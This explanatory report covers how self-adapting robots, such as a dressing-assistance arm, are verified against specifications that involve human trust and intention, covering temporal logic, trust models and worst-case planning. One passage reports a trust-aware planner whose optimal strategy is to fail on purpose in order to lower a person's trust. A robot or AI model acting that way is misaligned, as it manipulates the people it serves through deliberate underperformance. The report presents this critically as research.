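# Verifying and validating self-adapting robots against specifications that include human trust and intention

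## What does it mean to verify a robot that adapts to people's trust and intentions?

Verifying an adaptive robot means trying to show, by proof, calculation or test, that it will still do what its designers specified as it changes its own behaviour while running. Some of these robots work in close contact with people, and may estimate how much a person trusts them or what the person intends to do next, then act on that estimate. Their requirements can then refer to states of mind, which sensors cannot measure directly.

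### A robot that helps a person to dress

A recurring example in this research is a robot arm that helps a disabled person put on a jacket. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the user sits next to the robot and asks for help by typing to a chatbot. A camera estimates the position of the user's body. The robot locates and grips the jacket, then draws the left sleeve over the hand and up past the wrist and elbow to the shoulder. For the right arm, typically the less impaired one, it only holds the jacket open. It then lets go and returns to its starting position.

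The robot adjusts much of this as it works. It changes the sleeve's path as the user's arm moves, and slows down if the user reports pain. It also measures the force on the sleeve, treating up to 15 newtons as normal and 15 to 35 as a possible snag. Above 35 newtons, roughly the weight of a 3.5-kilogram bag, it pauses and asks the user to free the cloth. If the user cannot, it backs off and tries a different path, and if that also fails, it abandons the task. In three trials the team switched these reactions off, and each time the force rose above 40 newtons and the user had to press the emergency stop. The users were two healthy members of the research group, so the trials provide evidence about the mechanism but hardly any about disabled people.

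### Verification, validation and the specification

A specification states precisely what a system must and must not do, and under what assumptions. Verification means showing that the system, or a model of it, satisfies the specification. Validation means showing that the specification and the models fit what people need and how they behave.

The 35-newton rule illustrates the difference. In one snag that Rafiq and colleagues logged, the robot paused about five milliseconds after the force crossed the limit, which verifies in one case that it followed the rule. Whether 35 newtons is the right limit is a matter for validation, because a robot could pass every check against the rule and still hurt someone. The number came from sessions in which an occupational therapist pulled a sleeve over the arms of seven healthy volunteers, who held postures common after a stroke. The team expects to revise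 it for elderly people and stroke patients.

*Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) ranks verification methods by how exhaustive they are. Model checking automatically searches all behaviours of a model for violations of the specification, but the model has to simplify the robot and the person drastically. A runtime monitor checks the running system against the specification and can trigger a safe response, such as a pause. Testing allows the most realistic conditions but gives the weakest guarantees, because it covers only the runs that were tried. Kress-Gazit and colleagues think no single method is enough, and stress that any guarantee holds only relative to the specification, including its assumptions.

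Specifications usually combine safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, with liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Both are necessary, because a robot can satisfy its safety properties without doing its task. A dressing robot that never moves will never pull too hard, and a self-driving car that waits for an empty motorway before merging will never collide with anyone. When a robot breaks a safety property, it does so at a definite moment. A pure liveness property has no such moment of failure, because a robot that has not finished its task might still finish later, so engineers often add a deadline.

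Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how events unfold over time, gives such requirements a compact form. Its basic vocabulary is small:

- G means "always". The formula G(tracking lost → robot stopped), where the arrow reads "implies", requires the robot to stand still at every moment at which it has lost track of the user. It adapts a requirement from Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, who put the dressing robot's requirements into formal language.
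- F means "eventually". The formula F(dressing complete) requires the jacket to be on at some point, however late. With a deadline, F[0,30](correction made) requires the robot to correct a problem within 30 seconds.
- P≥p means "with probability at least p". The formula P≥0.9[F(dressing complete)] requires at least a 90% chance that the dressing eventually succeeds. Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, set this requirement for the robot, along with a chance below 10% that it abandons the task.

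Calculating a probability requires a model that assigns chances to events, such as how often a sleeve snags or how often the user manages to free it. Some of these chances describe the user's behaviour. Calculation also can't settle some questions, such as whether a stop at the user's own request should count against the 10%. In the trials where the robot asked for help, 6 of the 31 serious snags ended with the user asking it to stop. If those stops count, a robot that obeys its user promptly could fail the requirement. Somebody has to decide what the requirement is for, which is again a matter of validation.

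### How the robot changes itself

A self-adaptive robot changes its own parameters, plans or software structure during operation in response to what it observes. The standard description of this process is the MAPE-K loop (monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge). *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) organises its research agenda for the field around this loop.

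Suppose the jacket sleeve catches on the user's elbow. In the monitor phase, the robot collects the rising force readings and the camera's estimate of the arm's position. In the analyse phase, it infers from the readings that the sleeve has probably snagged and predicts whether the snag will get worse. In the plan phase, it chooses whether to slow down, take another path, or ask the user. In the execute phase, it carries out that choice. In every phase, the robot draws on the knowledge base, a store of past experience, current conditions and the results of earlier actions, which it updates as it goes. Some designs also check the plan before the robot may execute it.

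The verification a robot needs depends on how much the loop changes. The smallest change is to a parameter, as when the dressing robot slows down after a report of pain. The original analysis still applies if it covered every speed in the permitted range. A new plan is a larger change, because a robot that backs off and finds another route for the sleeve may make a movement that nobody examined beforehand. The engineers then need either an argument that covers every plan the planner could produce or a check on each plan as it appears.

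The deepest change is to a model that the robot has learned. In the design of Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, the robot holds a probabilistic model of the dressing task and revises its chances from sensor data and the user's responses. After k observations, the new estimate of a chance is

p_new = (c₀ / (c₀ + k)) · p_start + (k / (c₀ + k)) · x̄

Here p_start is the designers' initial estimate, c₀ sets how much weight it carries, and x̄ is the average of what the robot has observed, with recent observations counting for more. If the initial snag probability is 0.2, c₀ is 10, and the weighted average over ten observations is 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.35. By the robot's estimate, a calculation that relied on 0.2 no longer describes the robot and its user, so a person or a program has to redo it.

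### Trust and intention

Trust here means a person's evaluation of whether the robot can and will do a given task, which influences whether the person relies on it. Similarly, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as an attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, a definition that *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) repeats.

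*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) finds no consensus on a definition of trust and reports a sociological objection to using the word for robots, which is that trust between people is mutual and carries the possibility of betrayal. A robot can disappoint its user but has no self-interest that would lead it to betray anyone, so a sociologist might say that roboticists are studying reliance rather than trust. This objection is much weaker against the narrower sense above than against talk of robots as trusted partners, because the narrower sense requires only that the person make a judgement that someone can check against the facts.

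Even in the narrow sense, trust differs from reliance, which is the act of depending on the robot. A user who has no other way to get dressed may rely on a robot she thinks is clumsy.

Trustworthiness is the robot's fitness to be relied on, whatever anyone believes about it. Neither trust nor trustworthiness can be inferred from the other. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, point out that trust also depends on the person and the setting, including how the person feels. Trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's trustworthiness. Overtrust is more trust than that, and undertrust is less. An overtrusting user of the dressing robot might say nothing about a tight sleeve, assuming the robot would have stopped if anything were wrong, while an undertrusting user might tense up or stop the robot for no good reason. More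 trust is therefore not always better, and Khavas (2020), in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, argues for calibrating trust rather than simply maximising it.

A person's intention is what they are committed to doing next or are trying to achieve. The idea of commitment owes much to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which organise what a person does over time (Bratman, 1987). For example, someone who intends to put on a jacket and go out will probably hold out the other arm when the first sleeve is on. A robot has to infer intention from what it can observe, and *Towards Cognitive Collaborative Robots* (2025) lists gaze, gesture, speech and posture among the usual clues.

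The dressing robot's chatbot sorts typed messages into categories that programmers call "intents", such as a request to be gentler or to abort. These are labels for commands, though they could be mistaken for the user's intentions. A user who types "stop" may intend to give up or just to pause to scratch her nose, and the chatbot gives the message the same label in both cases.

### Where trust and intention enter a specification

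A specification can include trust or intention as an assumption about the person, a hidden variable that the robot estimates, or a requirement. A project may use all three, and what a successful proof establishes depends on how the specification treats trust or intention.

Assumptions are the easiest to overlook. In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021) drew a flow chart of the dressing task that assumed the user follows the expected sequence. Their hazard analysis then listed sudden movements, distraction and changes of intention among the things that could go wrong. A requirement that includes such an assumption might read "the robot completes the dressing in at least 90% of runs, provided that the user still wants the jacket on and cooperates at each step". Trust can also be an assumption, for example that the user trusts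 the robot enough to keep their arm relaxed.

Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the guarantee applies only while the assumption holds. If the user changes her mind with the sleeve at her elbow, the 90% requirement no longer applies, so the robot cannot violate it, whatever it does next. Kress-Gazit and colleagues still favour writing such assumptions down, because doing so shows when the guarantee stops applying and lets designers plan for those cases.

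A robot that estimates the person's state can respond when the person changes their mind. It needs a human model, which is a mathematical description of the person's behaviour, trust or intention. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) describes a dressing robot that adapts to its user's perceived state. The robot can use a fast classifier of medium accuracy or a slower, more accurate one. A requirement about intention might be that whenever the robot estimates a probability above 0.8 that the user wants to withdraw the arm, it stops pulling within one second, written as G(estimate > 0.8 → F[0,1](pulling stopped)).

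This formula describes the robot's estimate, not the user. If the estimator misses one withdrawal in ten, the robot can satisfy the formula on every run and still pull against the user's wishes in a tenth of withdrawals. To draw conclusions about the user, engineers also need the estimator's error rate, which they can learn only from data about people. They can limit the harm from estimation errors with a safety envelope, a set of limits on motion and force that apply whatever the robot estimates about trust or intention. The pause above 35 newtons is one such limit.

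The most ambitious option is to write a requirement on trust itself. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) defines trust as the user's estimate of the probability that the machine will succeed, and overtrust as an estimate higher than the true probability. The requirement that the user never overtrusts the dressing robot is then G(estimated reliability ≤ actual reliability), where the estimate is now the user's rather than the robot's. One could write a similar lower bound against undertrust. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues give a reason to do so when they class repeated delays and false alarms as an "annoyance" hazard, which is physically harmless but can make the user lose trust in the robot.

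Requirements of this kind seem to be rare. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from standards, reports and research papers. Its classification has no category for trust itself, although some categories cover information that helps people calibrate their trust. According to Kress-Gazit and colleagues, trust goes beyond typical safety and liveness properties and needs formalisms that can capture it.

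Overtrust also has to be measured. Because nobody can observe the user's estimate of the robot's reliability, Okamura and Yamada infer overtrust from choices: a person overtrusts if they hand a task to the machine when they would have done it better themselves. This test misses some cases that meet the definition. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time, the user believes it succeeds 99% of the time, and the user alone would succeed 40% of the time, the user overtrusts the robot but is still right to use it, so the test does not detect the overtrust. The comparison hardly works for someone who cannot dress without help, because she has no real alternative to choose.

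## Why is this harder than verifying an ordinary robot?

An ordinary robot here means something like a welding arm in a locked cage. Engineers can read its position from sensors, and one model of its motion fits every arm of the same type. They check that model against the specification and then install the software they checked. The requirement that the arm stays inside the cage has a clear pass criterion, and the steel responds the same way regardless of how well earlier welds went.

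These conveniences disappear when a robot adapts to a person. Kress-Gazit and colleagues divide the problems into writing useful specifications, dealing with people's adaptation to the robot, and dealing with the differences between people. With a self-adaptive robot, verification must also deal with changes in the robot itself. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. Even with a perfect trust sensor, for example, someone would still have to decide how much trust is acceptable.

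### Nobody can observe the user's trust directly

A monitor checks a requirement on a running robot by determining whether a formula is true at each moment. For the 35-newton rule, it reads a force sensor. No sensor measures the user's trust, so *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) treats trust as a hidden state that the robot has to estimate.

Engineers cannot measure trust directly, so they rely on indirect signals. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, want robots to manage trust during missions such as search and rescue. Their candidate signals include people's gaze and how closely a person's movements synchronise with the robot's. Gaze tracking only works if people wear or carry sensors, which is unlikely in a team that forms during an emergency. Questionnaires are easier to give before a mission, but respondents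 interpret the same words differently.

The stand-ins for trust can also contradict each other. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people complied with irreversible requests from a visibly faulty home robot while rating it as less trustworthy. For the same people, a monitor would have reported low trust if it used the ratings and high trust if it used compliance.

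For safety purposes, behaviour seems to be better evidence than trust ratings, because people can give a robot a low rating and still follow it when it is faulty. But behaviour shows reliance, which is not the same as trust. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow a machine's advice. Such a count would reveal little about whether someone trusts a robot they need to get dressed.

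Trust, like the wear in a gearbox, is hidden and has to be estimated. Engineers can later open the gearbox to check their estimate of wear, but they have no comparable check for trust. They can only measure a trust estimator's error rate against another indirect measure of trust, and any conclusion about the user depends on that error rate.

### The person adapts while the robot adapts

People change how they treat a machine as they get used to it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that operators become less cautious, cut corners and steer closer to obstacles, and may give a robot less input as they come to trust it. People also change over hours, as when they tire in the evening, and over months, as when a patient's abilities improve or deteriorate.

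This undermines a step that engineers usually take without comment, which is to describe the robot's surroundings once and then improve the robot against that description. If a new part fails less often than the old one and everything else stays the same, the whole system fails less often, but other things may change when the system includes a person.

An invented example shows how badly this can go. A robot faults in 1% of its tasks, and a wary user catches 90% of the faults before they do any harm. The chance that a task ends in an uncaught fault is

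uncaught faults = fault rate × (1 − catch rate)

which gives 0.1%, within a specified limit of 0.2%. An update then halves the fault rate to 0.5%. The user sees the robot go wrong less often, trusts it more, watches it less, and now catches only 40% of the faults.

| Invented case | Fault rate | User catches | Uncaught faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old robot, wary user | 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| New robot, if the user had stayed wary | 0.5% | 90% | 0.05% |
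| New robot, trusting user | 0.5% | 40% | 0.3% |

The better robot has made the team less safe and put it over the limit. An engineer who reused the old catch rate of 90% would have calculated 0.05% and approved the update with a fourfold margin, but that rate described how this user behaved with the old robot. To stay within the limit with the new one, the user would have to catch at least 60% of the faults.

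Something similar happened in an experiment without a robot. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, paid online workers to sort objects into defective and not defective with the help of an AI adviser. For each object, workers could accept its advice and risk a large penalty, or get the right answer and earn nothing. Halfway through 150 rounds, the adviser's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. When the update introduced mistakes on objects that the old adviser had got right, the teams earned less than they would have with no update. When it only removed mistakes, they earned more.

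In the experiment, the improved adviser's mistakes had moved to places where the workers had learned to trust it. This mechanism differs from the one in the invented example, where the user relaxes because the robot has improved. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that a better machine can make a worse team, but it doesn't show that a safer robot makes its user careless.

One could model the adaptation by adding trust as a variable that affects the catch rate and analysing the robot and the user together. That would fix the error in the table, provided someone knew how trust would respond to a robot that nobody had used. It gets harder when the robot is responding too. Kress-Gazit and colleagues warn of feedback loops that can settle into good or bad patterns, and suggest that different driving cultures may have arisen this way.

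The dressing robot and its user could get into a bad feedback loop. A nervous user tenses her arm, which raises the force on the sleeve, so the robot slows down and pauses. She takes the pauses as a sign of trouble and tenses more. The robot learns that sleeves often snag on this user, but they snag partly because of how it treats her, so its estimate might be wrong as soon as it changes its behaviour.

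The slowest changes are the easiest to miss. Pagliarani and colleagues describe hardware that wears out while the user's confidence grows through months of uneventful use. In their view, the most important case is the user who overtrusts the robot after many routine handovers, which single-session studies cannot detect. Likewise, probabilities calculated for a single dressing session may be right for the first morning but wrong for the three-hundredth.

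### There is no typical user

Engineers normally verify one model of a robot and apply the result to every copy. Kress-Gazit and colleagues accept this for robots of the same type, but point out that there is no model of a "typical" human. Users differ in age, ability, background, and whether they expect a robot to be assertive or meek.

A robot can meet its limit on average and still exceed it for some users. Suppose that half the users of the updated robot catch 95% of its faults and the other half catch 35%. On average they catch 65%, so 0.175% of tasks end in an uncaught fault, which is within the limit of 0.2%. For the less watchful half, the figure is 0.325%. The limit as written does not specify whether it applies to all users together or to each of them. An average might be acceptable to a factory owner counting stoppages, but it is not much use to someone whom the robot dresses every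 morning.

The alternative is to fit the model to the individual user. This requires data about that user, and the robot has the least data at the beginning, when the user is also least familiar with the robot. The verification then has to be repeated for each user or cover a range of possible users.

For some purposes, one crude model works for everyone. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of driver-assistance systems that track the driver's gaze and suggest a break if the driver stares or hardly moves their eyes. These systems can ignore most differences between drivers because sleepiness looks much the same in everyone. Trust doesn't seem to show itself as consistently from person to person.

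Engineers also cannot rely on a cautious default for trust, as they usually can for force. In a worked example of a robot handing a cup of water to a hospital patient, Pagliarani and colleagues recommend separate safety limits for patients, visitors and staff, and the stricter limits whenever the robot cannot tell who is in front of it. That makes sense for force because less force is usually safer, but trust can be too high or too low. If a robot treats every unknown user as overtrusting and keeps warning them about its faults, it will put off those who already trusted it too little.

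### The verified robot is not the one that ends up running

A verification result normally applies to one version of a system and one specification. A self-adaptive robot can change its parameters, plans or learned models, so it may no longer match the version that was verified. Sartaj and colleagues add that the requirements may also have to change while the robot is in use, and that with current methods it is hard to update them while keeping them consistent and preserving the safety guarantees.

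For example, an occupational therapist might decide that a user's shoulder has become more painful and lower the dressing robot's force limit from 35 newtons to 25. The robot would then pause more often and might abandon more sessions, so a change that appears only to improve safety could make it fail the requirement to complete at least 90% of sessions. Every earlier result that depended on the old limit would need rechecking, perhaps that same morning.

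It also matters who is allowed to change the requirements. If the robot can relax its own requirements, satisfying them shows very little, because it could have done so just by relaxing them. A sensible design would probably let the robot adjust some requirements within fixed bounds that people set. Engineers would then have to verify the robot against every requirement it could choose.

After a software change, engineers usually run regression tests, which check that the parts that used to work still do. Sartaj and colleagues call for new regression tests for the adaptation loop and for learned components, and found only a limited number of studies that test self-adaptive behaviour. A system's overall score can be good even when its behaviour has changed a lot for the user. Bansal and colleagues retrained a program that predicts deaths in hospital, using 5,000 examples instead of 200. A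 standard measure of its performance rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new version was right in only 40% of the cases that the old one had got right. A doctor who had learned when to believe the old version would have to relearn when to believe the new one.

When an update goes wrong, the usual remedy is to restore the previous version, and Sartaj and colleagues include such rollbacks in their plans for fleets of robots. But a rollback doesn't restore the user's earlier ability to catch faults. In the invented example, the robot would return to its old fault rate of 1%, while the user, at least for a while, would still catch only 40% of the faults. The rate of uncaught faults would be 0.6%, which is twice the rate with the update and six times the rate at which the same software originally passed.

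### Trust has no agreed pass mark

Suppose that someone did invent a reliable way to measure trust. A requirement would still need a threshold. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for trust calibration in AI systems, makes the choice explicit. It defines the gap between a person's trust H and the machine's estimated trustworthiness M at time t as

Δ_t = H_t − M_t

and counts the person as well calibrated when the size of the gap is at most τ. The designer chooses τ, and should choose a smaller value when the risks are higher. A program can check the inequality easily enough, but the result depends on τ. The dressing robot's limit of 35 newtons at least came from measurements of sleeves on people's arms. It is hard to say what measurement would do the same for τ.

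In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to derive cut-offs for trust from data. More than 900 people watched a short video about either police facial recognition or payment by face scan, answered nine questions on a 1-to-5 scale, and described their trust in words. From the answers, the team proposed treating an average score of 2.30 or less as undertrust, 2.31 to 3.60 as adequate trust, and 3.61 or more as overtrust.

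The top range corresponds roughly to people who said they trusted the system completely. The study did not measure how well either system worked, so a score of 4 would count as overtrust even if the system deserved that much trust. Beltrão and colleagues say their ranges are not normative and depend on context. The ranges may be useful as a prompt to look more closely at a group of users, but not as a condition for approving a robot.

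Webb and Hunt aim for trust that is "good enough" for the task rather than a fixed level. They expect the necessary level to rise in morally sensitive situations, such as a choice between continuing a search and helping a civilian to safety. The team can also lower the necessary level by giving a person more control of the robot. This seems a realistic account of how teams work, but it means that the threshold depends on the situation, and somebody would have to specify how before anyone could prove anything about it.

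Using trust as the criterion is also a problem because a team can be unsafe even when the user's trust is accurate. In the invented example, the user of the updated robot may correctly believe that it works properly in 99.5% of tasks, but the team still breaks its safety limit. The wary user of the old robot may have trusted it less than it deserved, and that team was within the limit. If the aim is to prevent injuries, it is probably better to set the limit on uncaught faults and use trust only to predict them. A separate requirement on trust makes sense when trust matters for another reason, such as when frightened users stop using a robot that would help them.

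### Research on safety proofs and on trust has developed separately

Salehi Fathabadi (2025) argues in *The Trust-Safety Divide*, a position paper from the University of Southampton, that the people who could solve these problems rarely work together. Formal verification researchers prove that robots respect safety limits but seldom ask whether people will rely on the robots sensibly. Researchers who study trust use questionnaires and experiments, which they seldom connect to a proof. Even verification work that includes people tends to treat them as components and leave out their trust.

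One example in the paper is a train control system proven never to cause a collision under specified conditions. Operators who do not understand its decisions override it by hand, which compromises safety. The proof is still correct, but it does not cover what the trains do after an override.

The evidence for the divide is weaker than the argument for it. The train operators are hypothetical, and a survey finding that only 44% of people feel comfortable with businesses using AI has little to do with verified robots. The paper also focuses on safe robots that people reject, whereas the invented update fails because the user accepts the robot too readily.

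There are many mathematical models of trust, but less agreement on what the word means. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) found 101 papers published between 2013 and 2023 that proposed a mathematical model of trust for a robot or similar agent and tested it in an experiment. But of the 34 articles that de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, ten did not define trust and only seven used a validated scale. Nine used their own questions, such as how trustworthy the robot appeared. A verification engineer who wanted to use a result from this literature would often have to decide first what it meant by trust.

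### Verifying against a worst-case user

A natural reply is that engineers should stop trying to model the user. If they can prove the robot is safe whatever the user does, it no longer matters what she believes or intends, how she differs from other people, or how she will change.

Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, show how a robot can plan on this basis. They treat the interaction as a zero-sum game, in which the person tries to make things go as badly as possible for the robot. If u is the robot's sequence of actions, w is the person's, and J(u, w) is the resulting cost, including the penalty for a collision, the robot looks for the plan that achieves

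min over u of max over w of J(u, w)

The robot commits to a plan first, and an imagined opponent picks the most damaging response. No real person can do worse to the robot than this opponent, as long as the physics model is right and the opponent could take every action a real person can.

Where such a proof is possible, it is very strong. In the invented example, a worst-case user catches no faults, so the robot meets the limit only if its own fault rate is at most 0.2%. Neither version meets that requirement, and the engineers would have to cut the original robot's fault rate to a fifth. The robot would then meet the limit however misplaced the user's trust was.

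Assuming a worst-case user means ignoring anything the user contributes, and many useful tasks depend on her contribution. A worst-case user never puts her arm into the sleeve, so nobody can prove that the dressing robot will ever finish. She might also jerk her arm towards the gripper at any moment, so the surest way to avoid hurting her is to stay out of reach. Christie and Losey similarly note that a drone sharing a room with a worker would have to keep moving away if the worker could do anything at any time. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that robots designed only to avoid contact may stop or withdraw so often that meaningful collaboration becomes impossible.

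Christie and Losey respond by limiting the opponent. The robot predicts what the person will do, and the opponent may depart from that prediction by at most λ, which the designer sets. In simulations with up to ten people walking to their own destinations, a larger λ led to fewer collisions when people strayed from the prediction, but also to longer detours. The planner searches for the worst response by random sampling in limited time, so it can miss that response.

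With a limited λ, the robot can be useful again, but the guarantee now depends on the assumption that people will stay within λ of the prediction. Engineers need data to support that assumption, and the right value may differ between users and may change as a user grows more confident and moves around the robot more freely. The worst-case approach therefore works best for a few physical limits, such as those in a safety envelope, that the robot can enforce without the user's help. To judge whether the robot will also get the jacket on, engineers still need a model of what the user is likely to do.

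## How are trust and intention modelled, and how well do the models match people?

Most models of trust and intention assume that the person has a hidden state, such as high trust or the intention to withdraw an arm. One part of the model describes how that state changes, and another describes how it affects what the person does. The robot observes the person's behaviour and infers the state using Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the states that better predicted that behaviour.

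### Estimating trust from choices

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* presents a model of trust that is small enough to work through by hand. In its study, 16 people in the United States used an online simulation of a hospital where robots delivered medicines. On each of 60 trials, the participant either sent a robot alone or steered it by remote control. Robots succeeded on 75% of their solo trips. After a failure, the robot gave a short or long explanation, apologised and made a promise, or denied that it was at fault.

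The study used an input-output hidden Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the latest events. It has these parts:

- The hidden state is trust, which is either high or low.
- The observation is the person's choice to send the robot alone or steer it. This choice also depends on whether the delivery goes to one room or several.
- The inputs are the choice itself, the outcome of a solo trip, and the robot's message after a failure.

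Let p be the probability that trust is high at the start of a trial. The robot first updates p on the person's choice:

p′ = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·l)

Here h and l are the probabilities of that choice under high and low trust. The robot then allows for the effect of the outcome on trust:

p_next = p′·s + (1 − p′)·r

Here s is the probability that high trust stays high, and r is the probability that low trust becomes high.

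In the fitted model, participants start with a probability p = 0.06 of having high trust. Suppose the first delivery is to one room and the person sends the robot alone. People with high trust always do this and people with low trust do it 51% of the time, so the probability rises to p′ = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.51) = 0.11. If the delivery succeeds, high trust stays high and low trust becomes high 21% of the time, so the new estimate is 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.21 = 0.30.

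On the next trial, the person sends the robot alone to several rooms, which raises the estimate to 0.46, and the robot fails. The estimate now depends on what the robot says:

| Message after the failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

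If the person had steered the robot on the one-room delivery, the trust estimate would have dropped to zero, whatever it was before, because in the fitted model people with high trust never steer on that delivery. The model would therefore treat someone who just felt like steering as having no trust.

The scoring also makes the hidden state hard to interpret. Participants earned 50 points for a successful solo trip, lost 100 for a failed one, and earned 30 for steering. At a 75% success rate, a solo trip was worth 12.5 points on average (0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100). Someone who knew the success rate and cared only about points would always have steered. People may have sent the robot alone because they trusted it, or because steering was tedious, and both count as trust in the model.

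OPTIMo, which Xu and Dudek introduced in 2015, applies similar reasoning to degrees of trust. It uses a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which others from one moment to the next. According to *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), its evidence is whether the robot succeeded, whether the person intervened, whether they reported a change in trust, and how they rated their trust from 0 to 1. Each user gets a separate copy of the model.

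Simpler models estimate trust by counting successes and failures. *TIP* (2023) lists several that treat trust as a Beta random variable. The basic form adds starting counts to the observed successes and failures, then divides successes by the total to get the average. With starting counts of one success and one failure, eight observed successes and two observed failures give 9/12, or 0.75. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) updates the estimate throughout a task.

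All these models give the robot's performance a central role. *When To Seek Help* (2024) offers some support for this, citing research that found trust depends more on the robot, including its reliability, than on the person's characteristics.

### Robots that plan around trust

A robot that can estimate a person's trust can also try to change it. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) includes trust in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when part of the state is hidden. In the paper's task, a robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves.

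The state has two parts: which objects remain, which the robot can see, and the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7, which it cannot. Trust determines b, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with a given object. The probability that the person lets it continue is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), where v = b × (reward for success) + (1 − b) × (reward for failure)

This model assumes a noisily rational person, who usually takes the better option but sometimes takes the worse one, especially when the two are close in value. The glass is worth 3 points if the robot succeeds and −9 if the glass breaks. A person who believes the robot has a 90% chance of success lets it continue with probability 0.86, but at 60% the probability falls to 0.14. For a bottle, worth 1 point or 0, the same change in belief lowers the probability only from 0.71 to 0.65. The robot can therefore start with the bottles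 to build trust and take the glass last.

Chen and colleagues compared this robot with one that ignored trust and took the glass first. The 201 online participants, who watched videos, intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass with the trust-aware robot. Among 20 people working with a real robot, interventions fell by 100% and 71%. These results support the plan more than the trust model behind it, because a designer could have guessed that starting with unbreakable objects would help.

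The evidence that trust improved the predictions is weak. On data from 222 other online participants, the trust-based model of people's choices had a log-likelihood of −153.37, compared with −156.40 for a model without trust (higher is better). But the trust-based model also had at least three more parameters. The Akaike information criterion, a standard correction for this, deducts 1 from the log-likelihood for each parameter, which roughly cancels the gain.

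The POMDP's best plan can also involve lowering trust. When the team gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass, let it fail on purpose and reduced the reward for bottles, the best plan was to try the can first. If the person did not intervene, the robot inferred high trust and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would take over the glass. This plan scored −1.36 on average over 10,000 simulated runs, against −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. In the experiments with people, the robot always succeeded, so it is unknown how they would react to deliberate failures. The model assumes that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, but deliberate failures might lead them to expect it.

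*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses a similar model to plan a robot's movements under temporal-logic requirements, so any error in the trust model affects whether the robot meets those requirements.

### Inferring what someone wants

Robots can infer intentions in much the same way. The designer lists possible goals and describes how a noisily rational person would act on each of them. In a common version, the probability of action a given goal g is

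P(a | g) ∝ e^(β·Q(a, g))

Q(a, g) measures how well the action serves the goal, and β sets how consistently the person chooses good actions. Bayes' rule then turns the observed action into a probability for each goal:

P(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) × P(g)

In an invented example, the dressing robot initially assigns a 10% probability that the user wants to withdraw her arm and 90% that she wants to continue. Holding still has a value of 0 under either goal, while pulling back has a value of 1 if she wants to withdraw and −1 if she wants to continue. She pulls back slightly. If β is 3, the probability that she wants to withdraw rises to 69%, but if β is 1, it rises only to 23%.

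Suppose the robot must stop pulling once this probability exceeds 80%. If each pull counts as separate evidence, the robot stops after two pulls when β is 3, but only after four when β is 1. The designer has to choose β or estimate it from data, and its value can determine whether the robot stops in time. A user with a tremor may need a lower β because she makes more movements that do not serve her goal, but a lower β also makes the robot respond more slowly when she does want to stop.

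### Tracking intentions that change

People change their minds, but the dressing example treats the goal as fixed. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, built a robot that updates its estimate of the person's intention 30 times a second. In their task, a person aligns four pairs of electrical connectors in any order and the robot pushes each pair together. If a connection fails, the person can take hold of the robot and guide it to try again.

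The robot tracks intentions at several levels. At the lowest level, it uses the person's wrist movements to infer where they are reaching. At the next level, it infers whether the person wants to work separately or guide the robot. If it infers that they want to guide it, it makes a third estimate of whether their hand is still approaching. If the hand heads elsewhere, the robot returns to its own work.

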